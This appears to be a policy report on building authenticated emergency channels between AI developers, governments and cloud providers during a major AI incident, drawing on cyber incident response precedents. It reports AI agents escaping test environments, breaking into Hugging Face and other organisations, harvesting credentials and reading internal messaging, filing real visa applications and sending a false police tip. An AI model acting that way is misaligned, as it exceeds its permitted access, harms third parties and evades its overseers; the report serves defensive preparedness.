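# Authenticated emergency communication channels for a major AI incident

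## What would an emergency channel for an AI incident have to do?

An emergency channel is a prepared route for urgent messages, together with the people, rules and checks at each end. Countries keep such channels for storms, nuclear accidents and military crises. A telephone number alone is not enough, because somebody has to answer it at any hour, know what the caller may ask for, and be able to tell the real caller from an impostor.

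An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or actions nobody instructed it to take. *AI Incident Management*, by Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes these incidents from attacks that target an AI system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. Its examples of incidents include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, failures in critical infrastructure, and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. Only a few of these would be urgent enough to need an emergency channel.

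Two narrower terms describe the cases closest to an emergency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cyber defence), uses "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The worst case is loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a situation where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results.

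### Reporting and emergency coordination

California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report AI incidents. But The Future Society, a policy non-profit, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Reporting produces a record, often days after the event, while emergency coordination requires joint action within minutes or hours.

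The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compared incident reporting with incident response in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed window after the incident, and its purpose is oversight. During a response, the internal teams and affected parties who have to contain the damage exchange information with one another in real time. The Forum warned governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond, and not to set deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The advice on deadlines is sound for reports, but an emergency call has to go out before the analysis is finished, and the caller has to be free to say so.

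### A real case and an invented one

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI agent had driven the whole attack, but they did not yet know whose agent it was.

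OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the next four days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems, but nobody yet had grounds to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on a third company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence that the other needed, but they realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

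Warnings also failed to reach the right people inside the two companies, a problem that a channel to the outside world would not have fixed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. At the victim company, alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity, so nobody on call was paged, according to SANS, a security training institute that drew on the company's own debrief.

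The second case is invented. At 02:10, staff on duty at an AI developer see signs in their monitoring that one of the company's agents is working outside its authorised systems, through accounts at two cloud providers. They don't know whether the agent is acting without instructions, an outsider has stolen its credentials, or a colleague has set up a job badly and told nobody. Whoever or whatever controls those accounts may also be reading the company's email and chat. The staff need to warn people outside the company, some of whom have never heard of them, and those people would have to believe the warning and act on it before morning.

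### The four links

How fast the messages must travel depends on how fast an agent can spread. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. A channel that takes a day to work is too slow for an intrusion like this. According to SANS, AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines at about 47 times the speed of human benchmarks. In December 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

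The developer has to reach its government. It should clear a duty officer in advance to make the call, since the chief executive and the lawyers are asleep at 02:10. The officer should call within minutes of a credible suspicion and ask only for an acknowledgement, the name of whoever will lead, and a check on whether other companies or agencies see the same activity. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government hotline with staff trained to recognise AI-related emergencies. In one of its scenarios, worried employees of an AI company could have alerted the government, but did not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

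A government agency then has to send a legal order or a request to those who can act, namely cloud providers, infrastructure operators and other AI developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two most direct measures: the developer can revoke or restrict access to the model, and compute providers can suspend or restrict the hardware the model would need to spread. Infrastructure operators may have to disconnect a system, and other developers may have to search their own logs. All this should start within minutes, or an hour or two at most.

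Precision matters as much as speed on this link, because a provider that closes the wrong accounts hurts uninvolved customers. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that responders who fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. The list of recipients can also grow during the investigation. A week after its first public statement on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services. Some calls will go straight from developer to provider, and the government needs to know about them, or the provider may receive conflicting requests.

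Governments have to reach each other when the developer, the accounts and the victims are in different countries. Each speaks through a designated official or a permanently staffed contact point. The recipient may have to preserve evidence or cut off accounts on its own territory. It may also have to hold back from retaliating, since an AI agent that probes a foreign network from rented servers can look like a state's attack. A first notice could often wait an hour or two, but not if the other government had already spotted the intrusion and was deciding how to respond.

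Officials should alert the public last, and in many incidents not at all. The alert should come from whichever authority normally issues public alerts and give people something to do, such as stop using a service, distrust a certain kind of message, or prepare for a power cut. If lives are in immediate danger, the alert has to go out within minutes. Otherwise, a few hours' delay does little harm and gives officials time to check the information.

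### What each message needs

A recipient on any of these links must establish six things about a message. The last column shows how each could go wrong in the hypothetical case.

| Property | Meaning | A failure after 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The message comes from the sender it names | An impostor calls a cloud provider in the developer's name |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed it on the way | Someone alters one account number, and the provider closes a hospital's account |
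| Authorisation | The sender has the right to give this warning or order | A real but junior employee orders the shutdown of a whole data centre |
| Freshness | The message belongs to the present situation | An intruder replays last month's genuine order to reopen the accounts |
| Confidentiality | Only the intended people can read it | The agent, or a person behind it, sees which accounts are about to close |
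| Delivery | It arrives in time, and the sender knows that it did | The warning sits in a mailbox that nobody opens until 08:00 |

Authentication checks that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it. This covers the first two rows, and cryptographic methods do it well. The properties in the other rows need separate arrangements, and their importance varies by link. A public alert does not need to be secret but must reach everyone, while an order to a cloud provider depends above all on authorisation. The properties also conflict, because every check that keeps an impostor out takes time and gives a genuine caller one more way to fail.

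A message can have all six properties and still be mistaken, because the properties concern the message and its sender, not what the agent is actually doing. Suppose the duty officer reaches the right official on a secure line and warns of a runaway agent, then learns from a colleague at 04:00 that the agent was running an approved test. Nobody forged, altered or delayed the warning, and the officer was authorized to give it, but there was no danger. OpenAI's inquiry of 17 July was somewhat similar. It was a genuine question from a real customer that might have been a victim, but the customer's own models turned out to be the intruders.

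Better authentication would not have helped in either case. It helps if the sender separates what the monitors recorded from what the staff infer, and says roughly how confident they are. The recipient can then choose a step that fits the evidence, such as freezing two accounts for an hour instead of closing a data centre.

### What sets AI incidents apart

Much of this applies equally to a flood or an ordinary cyberattack, but in an AI incident a private company usually holds the decisive evidence. A weather service has its own radar, whereas the model, the logs and the record of the agent's instructions are on the developer's machines. Because developers are in this unique position, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that they build their own protocols for reporting worrying behaviour and internal circuit-breakers for containment. The government therefore depends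 on a company that may have commercial reasons to wait, and that may not have noticed anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that three of them had broken into the live systems of three organisations only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents dated back to April, as Moyo (2026) reported in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. An emergency channel would not have helped in the intervening months, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

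The cause of an incident may be unclear for days, but it affects whom to call. Stolen credentials are a matter for the police or counter-intelligence, while a malfunction is mainly one for the developer's own engineers. OpenAI recalls in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July intrusion primarily as a security issue. It later attributed the intrusion to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies, roughly ones that nobody wanted them to use, to solve hard tasks. According to Japan AISI, ordinary incident response handles several things badly, including system decisions whose reasons cannot be observed. The official label can also depend on the cause, since NIST, NSA and CISA do not count it as a control incident when an agent merely follows instructions that an attacker has planted. The staff at 02:10 cannot determine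 the cause before they call, so the channel has to accept a warning with the cause left blank.

The suspect system may also be able to read or write on the responders' own network. OpenAI found that in July its agents harvested credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and gained access to it. An agent with that kind of access could read the plan for shutting it down, or post a false all-clear under an employee's name. Human intruders also read their victims' mail, but an agent can read every message as it arrives and respond at once.

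Voices and documents have also become easy to imitate. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, and a language model can draft a plausible official order in seconds. In the invented case, staff who no longer trust their email and chat will probably turn to the telephone. The night operator at the cloud provider will get a call from a stranger who claims to work for an AI developer and wants an account closed. Twenty minutes later, someone with the same voice may call to say the request was a mistake. Unless a way to check was set up in advance, the operator will have no better reason to believe one call than the other.

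## How do AI developers and governments warn each other today?

As of December 2026, developers and governments can file reports with each other in several ways, but they have hardly any way to raise an alarm. State and European rules set deadlines, mostly measured in days, for written reports on a narrow set of events. US agencies have published voluntary guidance. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but in mid-November the official in charge was still working out how they should do so.

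### The reporting laws

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that one of its agents has broken out of a test (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Reporting duties in the US come from state laws. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice that developers sign voluntarily adds deadlines.

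| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York State, which is creating an office for this in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
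| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office in Brussels and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's 24-hour rule comes closest to an emergency call, but the company has to choose which authority suits the incident. If an AI agent were interfering with a hospital's systems, the duty officer would have to decide whether to call the city police, the FBI or a health department.

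None of these rules requires a staffed line. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a "mechanism" for reports from developers and the public. Each report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A web form would be enough. The same office already runs a warning centre that takes calls day and night about chemical spills and other emergencies, and California could presumably add AI incidents to the centre's work at little cost.

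The definitions exclude most of what has actually happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

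New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below their threshold, as the think tank GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

OpenAI did report that intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

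How soon a company must report an incident depends as much on when the deadline starts running as on its length. When New York's governor announced the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from *determining* that an incident had occurred. Under that description, a company could investigate for three weeks before concluding that there had been an incident, and still be on time if it reported two days later.

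In the invented case, none of this would oblige the staff to call anyone that night, because nobody has been injured and they have no evidence yet that anyone is about to be. If the agent had broken into the cloud accounts and the company had signed the EU Code, the company would have five days to write to Brussels. The staff may call sooner, but the laws don't provide a phone number.

### The October 2026 guidance

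The *Key Practices* of NIST, NSA and CISA go further than the laws by covering events that affect nobody outside the company and by addressing preparation as well as reporting. The agencies published them on 16 October, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The practices are voluntary, so they do not oblige companies to report anything.

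The guidance has ten practices in five stages:

1. Prepare: design technical controls and get the organisation and its staff ready.
2. Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
3. Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the undesired activity.
4. Recover: verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly.

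The agencies want companies to consult all ten stages throughout an incident, so the stages don't have to be completed in order. But a team that did follow the list in order at 02:10 would restart its agents before it warned the cloud providers. The emergency call belongs in the third stage, with the shutdown.

The three agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be monitoring staff catching an agent trying stolen credentials that had expired. Near-misses rarely need an emergency call, but they show which controls are close to failing, and reporting them gives staff practice in using the channel.

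The guidance also separates cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. An agent can cause both at once, as at Hugging Face, but it can also cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by moving machinery or making payments without authorization. A government line staffed only by cybersecurity specialists would therefore be the wrong place to report some control incidents.

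The agencies have not described the threshold consistently. Under the guidance, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", but in its press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company could cite the press release to justify staying silent about an agent that had got loose only on its internal network. The guidance also has each company set its own severity criteria and scores, and defers further work on scoring. Until there is a common scale, an official who hears "severity two" from one developer can't compare it with another's.

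Two of the preparatory practices apply directly to an emergency channel. Companies should run drills that include the reporting steps, and they should open inbound channels for outsiders to report control incidents. In July, a known inbound address at each company might have shortened the four days that OpenAI and Hugging Face took to connect their investigations. But a victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it would still have to call every developer, or someone who can ask them all at once.

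Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance creates channels for passing information about incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. It also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. These demands are sensible, but companies can't meet most of them in the first hour. According to Johnson, executives should take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. That is reasonable for a restart, but it could delay a pause at 02:10 by hours unless the executives have told the night staff in advance what they are allowed to do.

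In December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The text partly supports this. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, not for the companies that such an agent might break into. The guidance describes victims as people who may submit a report and with whom the developer should coordinate. How soon they hear anything depends on the developer, which is following voluntary advice and may fear a lawsuit. In the agencies' defence, hospitals and software companies already have guidance on handling intrusions, and most of it applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But victims lack a quick way to find out that the intruder is an AI agent, which developer it came from, and who there can stop it.

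### What the White House asked for

The US government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up incident reporting within days of its creation. Its first "action" came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

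The task force then adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Hoefer reports that at the same meeting, its first formal one, in mid-October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and similar events. So the demand for immediate disclosure came before there was an agreed way to comply with it. In an interview with The Information, Michael vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate with the government.

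A month later, on 12 November, the task force advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, for at least the next 12 months. Officials argued that the old standards for regulatory action may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing information, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), an article on a software company's news page. At that meeting, Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies.

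On 3 December the Trump AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord on AI safety. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Political Wire relayed in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor may well improve a company's monitoring, but the company's duty officer still needs someone in government who will answer a call about an incident.

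The liability advice is addressed to federal agencies, so it does not bind state attorneys general or stop a victim from suing. Because it is only advice, each agency will decide how and when to follow it.

At the November meeting, officials also discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A developer could learn from such reports that its agent had escaped before its own monitoring detected it. But the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats, was due to expire in December, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

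### Where the time goes

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 show which part of a warning takes longest. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. According to Hoefer, it submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

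In the other case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Little harm followed because the tip had been marked as spam, according to *Fortune*. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

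The delay has three parts. The time to detect runs from the agent's action until someone at the company notices it, which took between seven and thirteen weeks in this case. The time to decide runs from then until the company concludes that it should tell someone. The time to notify is how long it then takes to find the right person and get the message to them. The published dates don't separate the last two, but together they took between a few days and a little over two weeks.

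If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of noticing the tip, it would have cut about two weeks from a delay of two to three months. The rest of the delay came before it noticed the tip, which was a monitoring problem. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part either, and might give companies a small incentive to monitor less closely.

When one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the long delay came at a different stage, in deciding to send a warning. OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the Australian government. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI emailed the notification to an inbox for the general public. The message may well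 have been authentic and accurate, but nobody could count on an official reading it that day.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. When a contractor runs the test, the developer, the contractor and the victims each have part of the evidence, so someone has to decide beforehand which of them will give the warning.

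A staffed government line would help most in the Australian case. An official who accepts incomplete information gives the company a reason to call before it finishes its investigation. Later, in September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

AI agents might also speed up detection by raising the alarm themselves, and a hotline for their reports has existed since September 2026. An agent that works alongside others may see one of them break a rule long before a human opens the logs. The Philadelphia tip, a false report from an AI agent to people who act on tips, shows the risk. An outsider could also plant instructions that make an honest agent send a false alarm. Whoever answers such a hotline should treat a message as a reason to check the developer's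 logs, and should do nothing drastic until someone at the developer has confirmed it.

### Sharing among developers

Developers also share information with each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's slides for NIST describe information sharing as continuous, running in several directions, and meant for collective learning and prevention. If one company finds a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their own models.

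The arrangement could be useful in an emergency because the participants already know each other. In the invented case, the duty officer could ask a contact at another developer whether they see traffic from the same two cloud accounts. The contact might recognise her voice, although a copied voice would now pass that test. But the agreement is between developers, so it would not reach the cloud providers' night staff, a hospital or a foreign ministry.

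In July the White House announced a wider group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that somebody might exploit later, so this too is mostly prevention. Roles during an actual incident remain unclear. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed its May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

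All these arrangements rely on having a developer to call. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself) that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. The company that released such a model cannot see what a copy is doing on someone else's computer or switch it off, so the first warning would have to come from victims or independent researchers. Matias and Zhang conclude that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

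### A telephone call within 24 hours

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a three-phase regime that comes closer to an emergency channel than any law in force.

Under one proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before deploying its system, roughly a set of claims about why the system does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Afterwards, the agency could demand information for its investigation and require other developers to strengthen their security. For the urgent phase, the proposal includes telephone lines staffed around the clock, modeled on those of the US nuclear regulator.

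This definition of an incident suits emergencies better than California's because it does not require a death or injury. If the developer had claimed that its agents cannot act outside authorised systems, the evidence on the monitors at 02:10 would weaken that claim, and the staff would have to report, whatever the cause.

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the proposal, admits that the definition must be neither so narrow that the agency misses real threats nor so wide that false alarms swamp the staff. A complicated definition also causes delay, because people need longer to decide whether an event qualifies. Reporting duties also depend on how developers word their claims. A vague claim is hard to weaken, so a company could reduce its duties by promising less.

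A more serious gap is timing. The developer writes its case before deployment, but the summer's breakouts happened during tests, often of models not yet on sale. The regime would need to require a case for each model before testing began. GovAI makes a related recommendation that reporting duties should cover training, evaluation and internal use.

A 24-hour deadline is also long for an emergency. The agents at Hugging Face spread in less than 13 hours, so a developer could have met the deadline and still called only after they had spread.

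The nuclear rules are stricter. When a US nuclear plant declares an emergency, its operator must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operations centre within an hour. For less serious events, the limit is four or eight hours. If the commission asks, the operator must keep the line open so officials can follow events as they develop. The full written report is due within 60 days, so the operator can make the first call with very little information.

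Nuclear operators classify emergencies by measurable conditions, such as radiation levels or the loss of cooling, and their staff have practised with these classes for decades. AI developers lack this advantage. They would have to write down comparable triggers, such as an agent using credentials nobody gave it or running on machines the company doesn't control. Nuclear regulators also know every plant and its control room in advance. A government could keep a similar list of the few companies that train the most advanced models, but not of everyone who runs an open model.

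### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory reporting is what happened in 2026. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. When companies could choose when to report, they waited weeks or months. A company that reports alone also gets all the bad publicity, and requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage. A clear rule also protects the duty officer, because nobody can blame her for not consulting the lawyers first if she has to call within the hour.

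Supporters of voluntary reporting worry that a legal duty would make reports less candid. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. This information helps prevent the next incident, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. If reporting is a legal duty with penalties, the company's lawyers will want to edit every sentence, and in an emergency there isn't time for that. Voluntary reporting can also cover events that no statute foresaw, such as a visa application from a test model, which fits none of California's four categories.

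The number of incidents is another difficulty. According to Johnson, many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If each required an urgent call, the officials on duty would soon stop treating the calls as urgent.

Aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reporting. US aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. For lesser errors and close calls, pilots can send a confidential report to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The same division would suit AI, with compulsory calls for a small number of dangerous events and protected voluntary reports for the rest.

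GovAI would go further and make near-miss reports mandatory. It would also test safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. These ideas are compatible if the protection covers the act of reporting but leaves the company responsible for the harm. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the consequences of careless testing by reporting promptly.

The protection also has to be clear before the incident begins. Under the November advice, a duty officer in California might expect leniency from a federal agency, but she couldn't know whether the state's attorney general or a cloud provider's lawyers would later use her words against her company. So she might say less than she knows, or wait for her company's lawyers before speaking.

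## What does cyber incident response show about coordinating many organisations?

Computer security specialists have been warning each other about fast-moving threats since the 1980s. They have most of what AI developers lack: staffed desks, contact lists, rules for passing on sensitive information, and people who have worked together before. This coordination grew out of a failure in November 1988, when a graduate student's self-spreading program crippled perhaps a tenth of the machines on the early internet. A friend of his sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they reached most administrators too late because the machines that relayed the mail were overloaded or disconnected. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency was funding a team at Carnegie Mellon University that anybody could call about future incidents.

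### Response teams, sharing centres and the Traffic Light Protocol

Most countries have a national response team, usually called a CERT or CSIRT, that takes reports, helps victims, warns others who may be exposed and calls its counterparts abroad. In the United States, CISA does this work. Several hundred teams belong to an association called FIRST, which keeps a directory of its members. To join, a team needs sponsors among the existing members, who check how it works. When someone from a team in Tokyo calls a team in Berlin, the Berlin team can look up the caller's team in the directory and call back.

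Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) do something similar within one industry. American banks set theirs up in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged such centres. Members report what they see on their networks, and the centre passes the reports on without the victim's name. Banks will often tell the centre things they would not volunteer to a regulator. In the invented case, a sharing centre could describe the agent's behaviour to hundreds of companies without naming the developer. But it couldn't make any of them act, and the warning would do little for a firm where nobody reads alerts at night. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for a sharing centre for AI, under the Department of Homeland Security.

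Recipients of a warning need to know whom they may tell. Among response teams, the sender marks the message with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, to show this.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
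| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If the duty officer marked her 02:10 warning RED, the operator who took the call could not pass it to the engineer who can freeze the accounts. AMBER would let the provider inform its clients, who on paper include whoever opened the suspicious accounts. AMBER+STRICT fits best. But the label is only a convention and has no legal force. A court can still demand the message, and the label does not stop an intruder who is reading the recipient's mail.

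### The national plan and the agency behind it

The US government's arrangements for a large cyber incident go back to a presidential directive of 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, divides the work into four lines of effort:

- Asset response: CISA leads, and helps victims protect their systems.
- Threat response: the Justice Department and the FBI lead, and investigate whoever is behind the attack.
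- Intelligence support: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads, through a small cyber centre.
- Affected entity response: the victim runs its own recovery. If the victim is a private company, the government typically stays out of this part but keeps itself informed.

The plan applies from level two of a zero-to-five severity scale. At level three the incident is "significant", and the government may convene a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the response. The group includes CISA, the FBI, the intelligence centre and the agencies responsible for the affected industries. Outsiders take part only in limited circumstances, so the two cloud providers might be absent while officials decide what to ask of them.

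The draft's definition of a cyber incident suits AI incidents better than the state reporting laws do. It covers any event on a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or data, even if nobody is injured and there is no human attacker. An AI agent operating in somebody else's cloud accounts would qualify immediately, whatever the cause.

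The four lines of effort fit less well, because they assume that the attacker and the victim are different parties. The developer in the invented case may be a victim of theft, the source of the attack, or both, and it is also the most useful witness. Under the draft, CISA would help it as a victim while the FBI investigated it as a possible culprit, and its lawyers would advise it with both in mind.

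CISA took comments on the draft into early 2025, during the change of administration. It does not appear to have published a final version, which leaves the 2016 plan in place. Parts of the draft are now out of date. In August 2025 the intelligence director's office announced that it would fold its cyber centre into other offices, and a month later CISA stopped funding the sharing centre that serves state and local governments.

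In November 2026, CISA also gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agreed way of briefing senior officials should save time during an incident, but developers can't learn from it what will happen after they call.

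It is doubtful that CISA has enough staff to carry out any plan. Around 1,000 workers have left, roughly a third of its staff at the start of 2025, and three senior House Democrats want a formal assessment of what the rest can do (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The agency is spending a year reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilds (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). At his confirmation hearing in November, the nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about budget and staffing (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

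### Conficker, SolarWinds and Log4j

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Every day the infected machines computed a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Researchers who had analysed the worm could compute the same list, so they registered the addresses before the worm's creators did. Security firms, academics, Microsoft and the registries that sell web addresses joined this effort, and they publicly announced the Conficker Working Group in February 2009. Within weeks the creators released a version that would choose among 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under more than 100 national and other top-level domains.

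The group now had about three weeks to persuade registries worldwide to block names at the request of people they had never met. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, knew the registries and made the introductions, and most of them cooperated in time. A week after the deadline, the malware's authors still managed to send out an update, using direct connections between infected machines.

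A review for the Department of Homeland Security credited the group with keeping the worm's creators from taking full control of it. The review described the group's worst failure as not cleaning the infected computers, and members complained that government agencies collected information but shared little in return. ICANN later created a procedure for quickly granting a registry a contract waiver when it has to act against a threat. A similar procedure could help cloud providers, since an operator who freezes a paying customer's account at night may be breaking a contract.

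The SolarWinds intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in updates to a network management program, and up to 18,000 organisations installed those updates from March 2020 onwards. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door only in December, after investigating a second phone that somebody had registered to an employee's account. FireEye published its findings on 13 December. That night CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the program by noon the next day. Within days the government formed a Unified Coordination Group, which worked until April.

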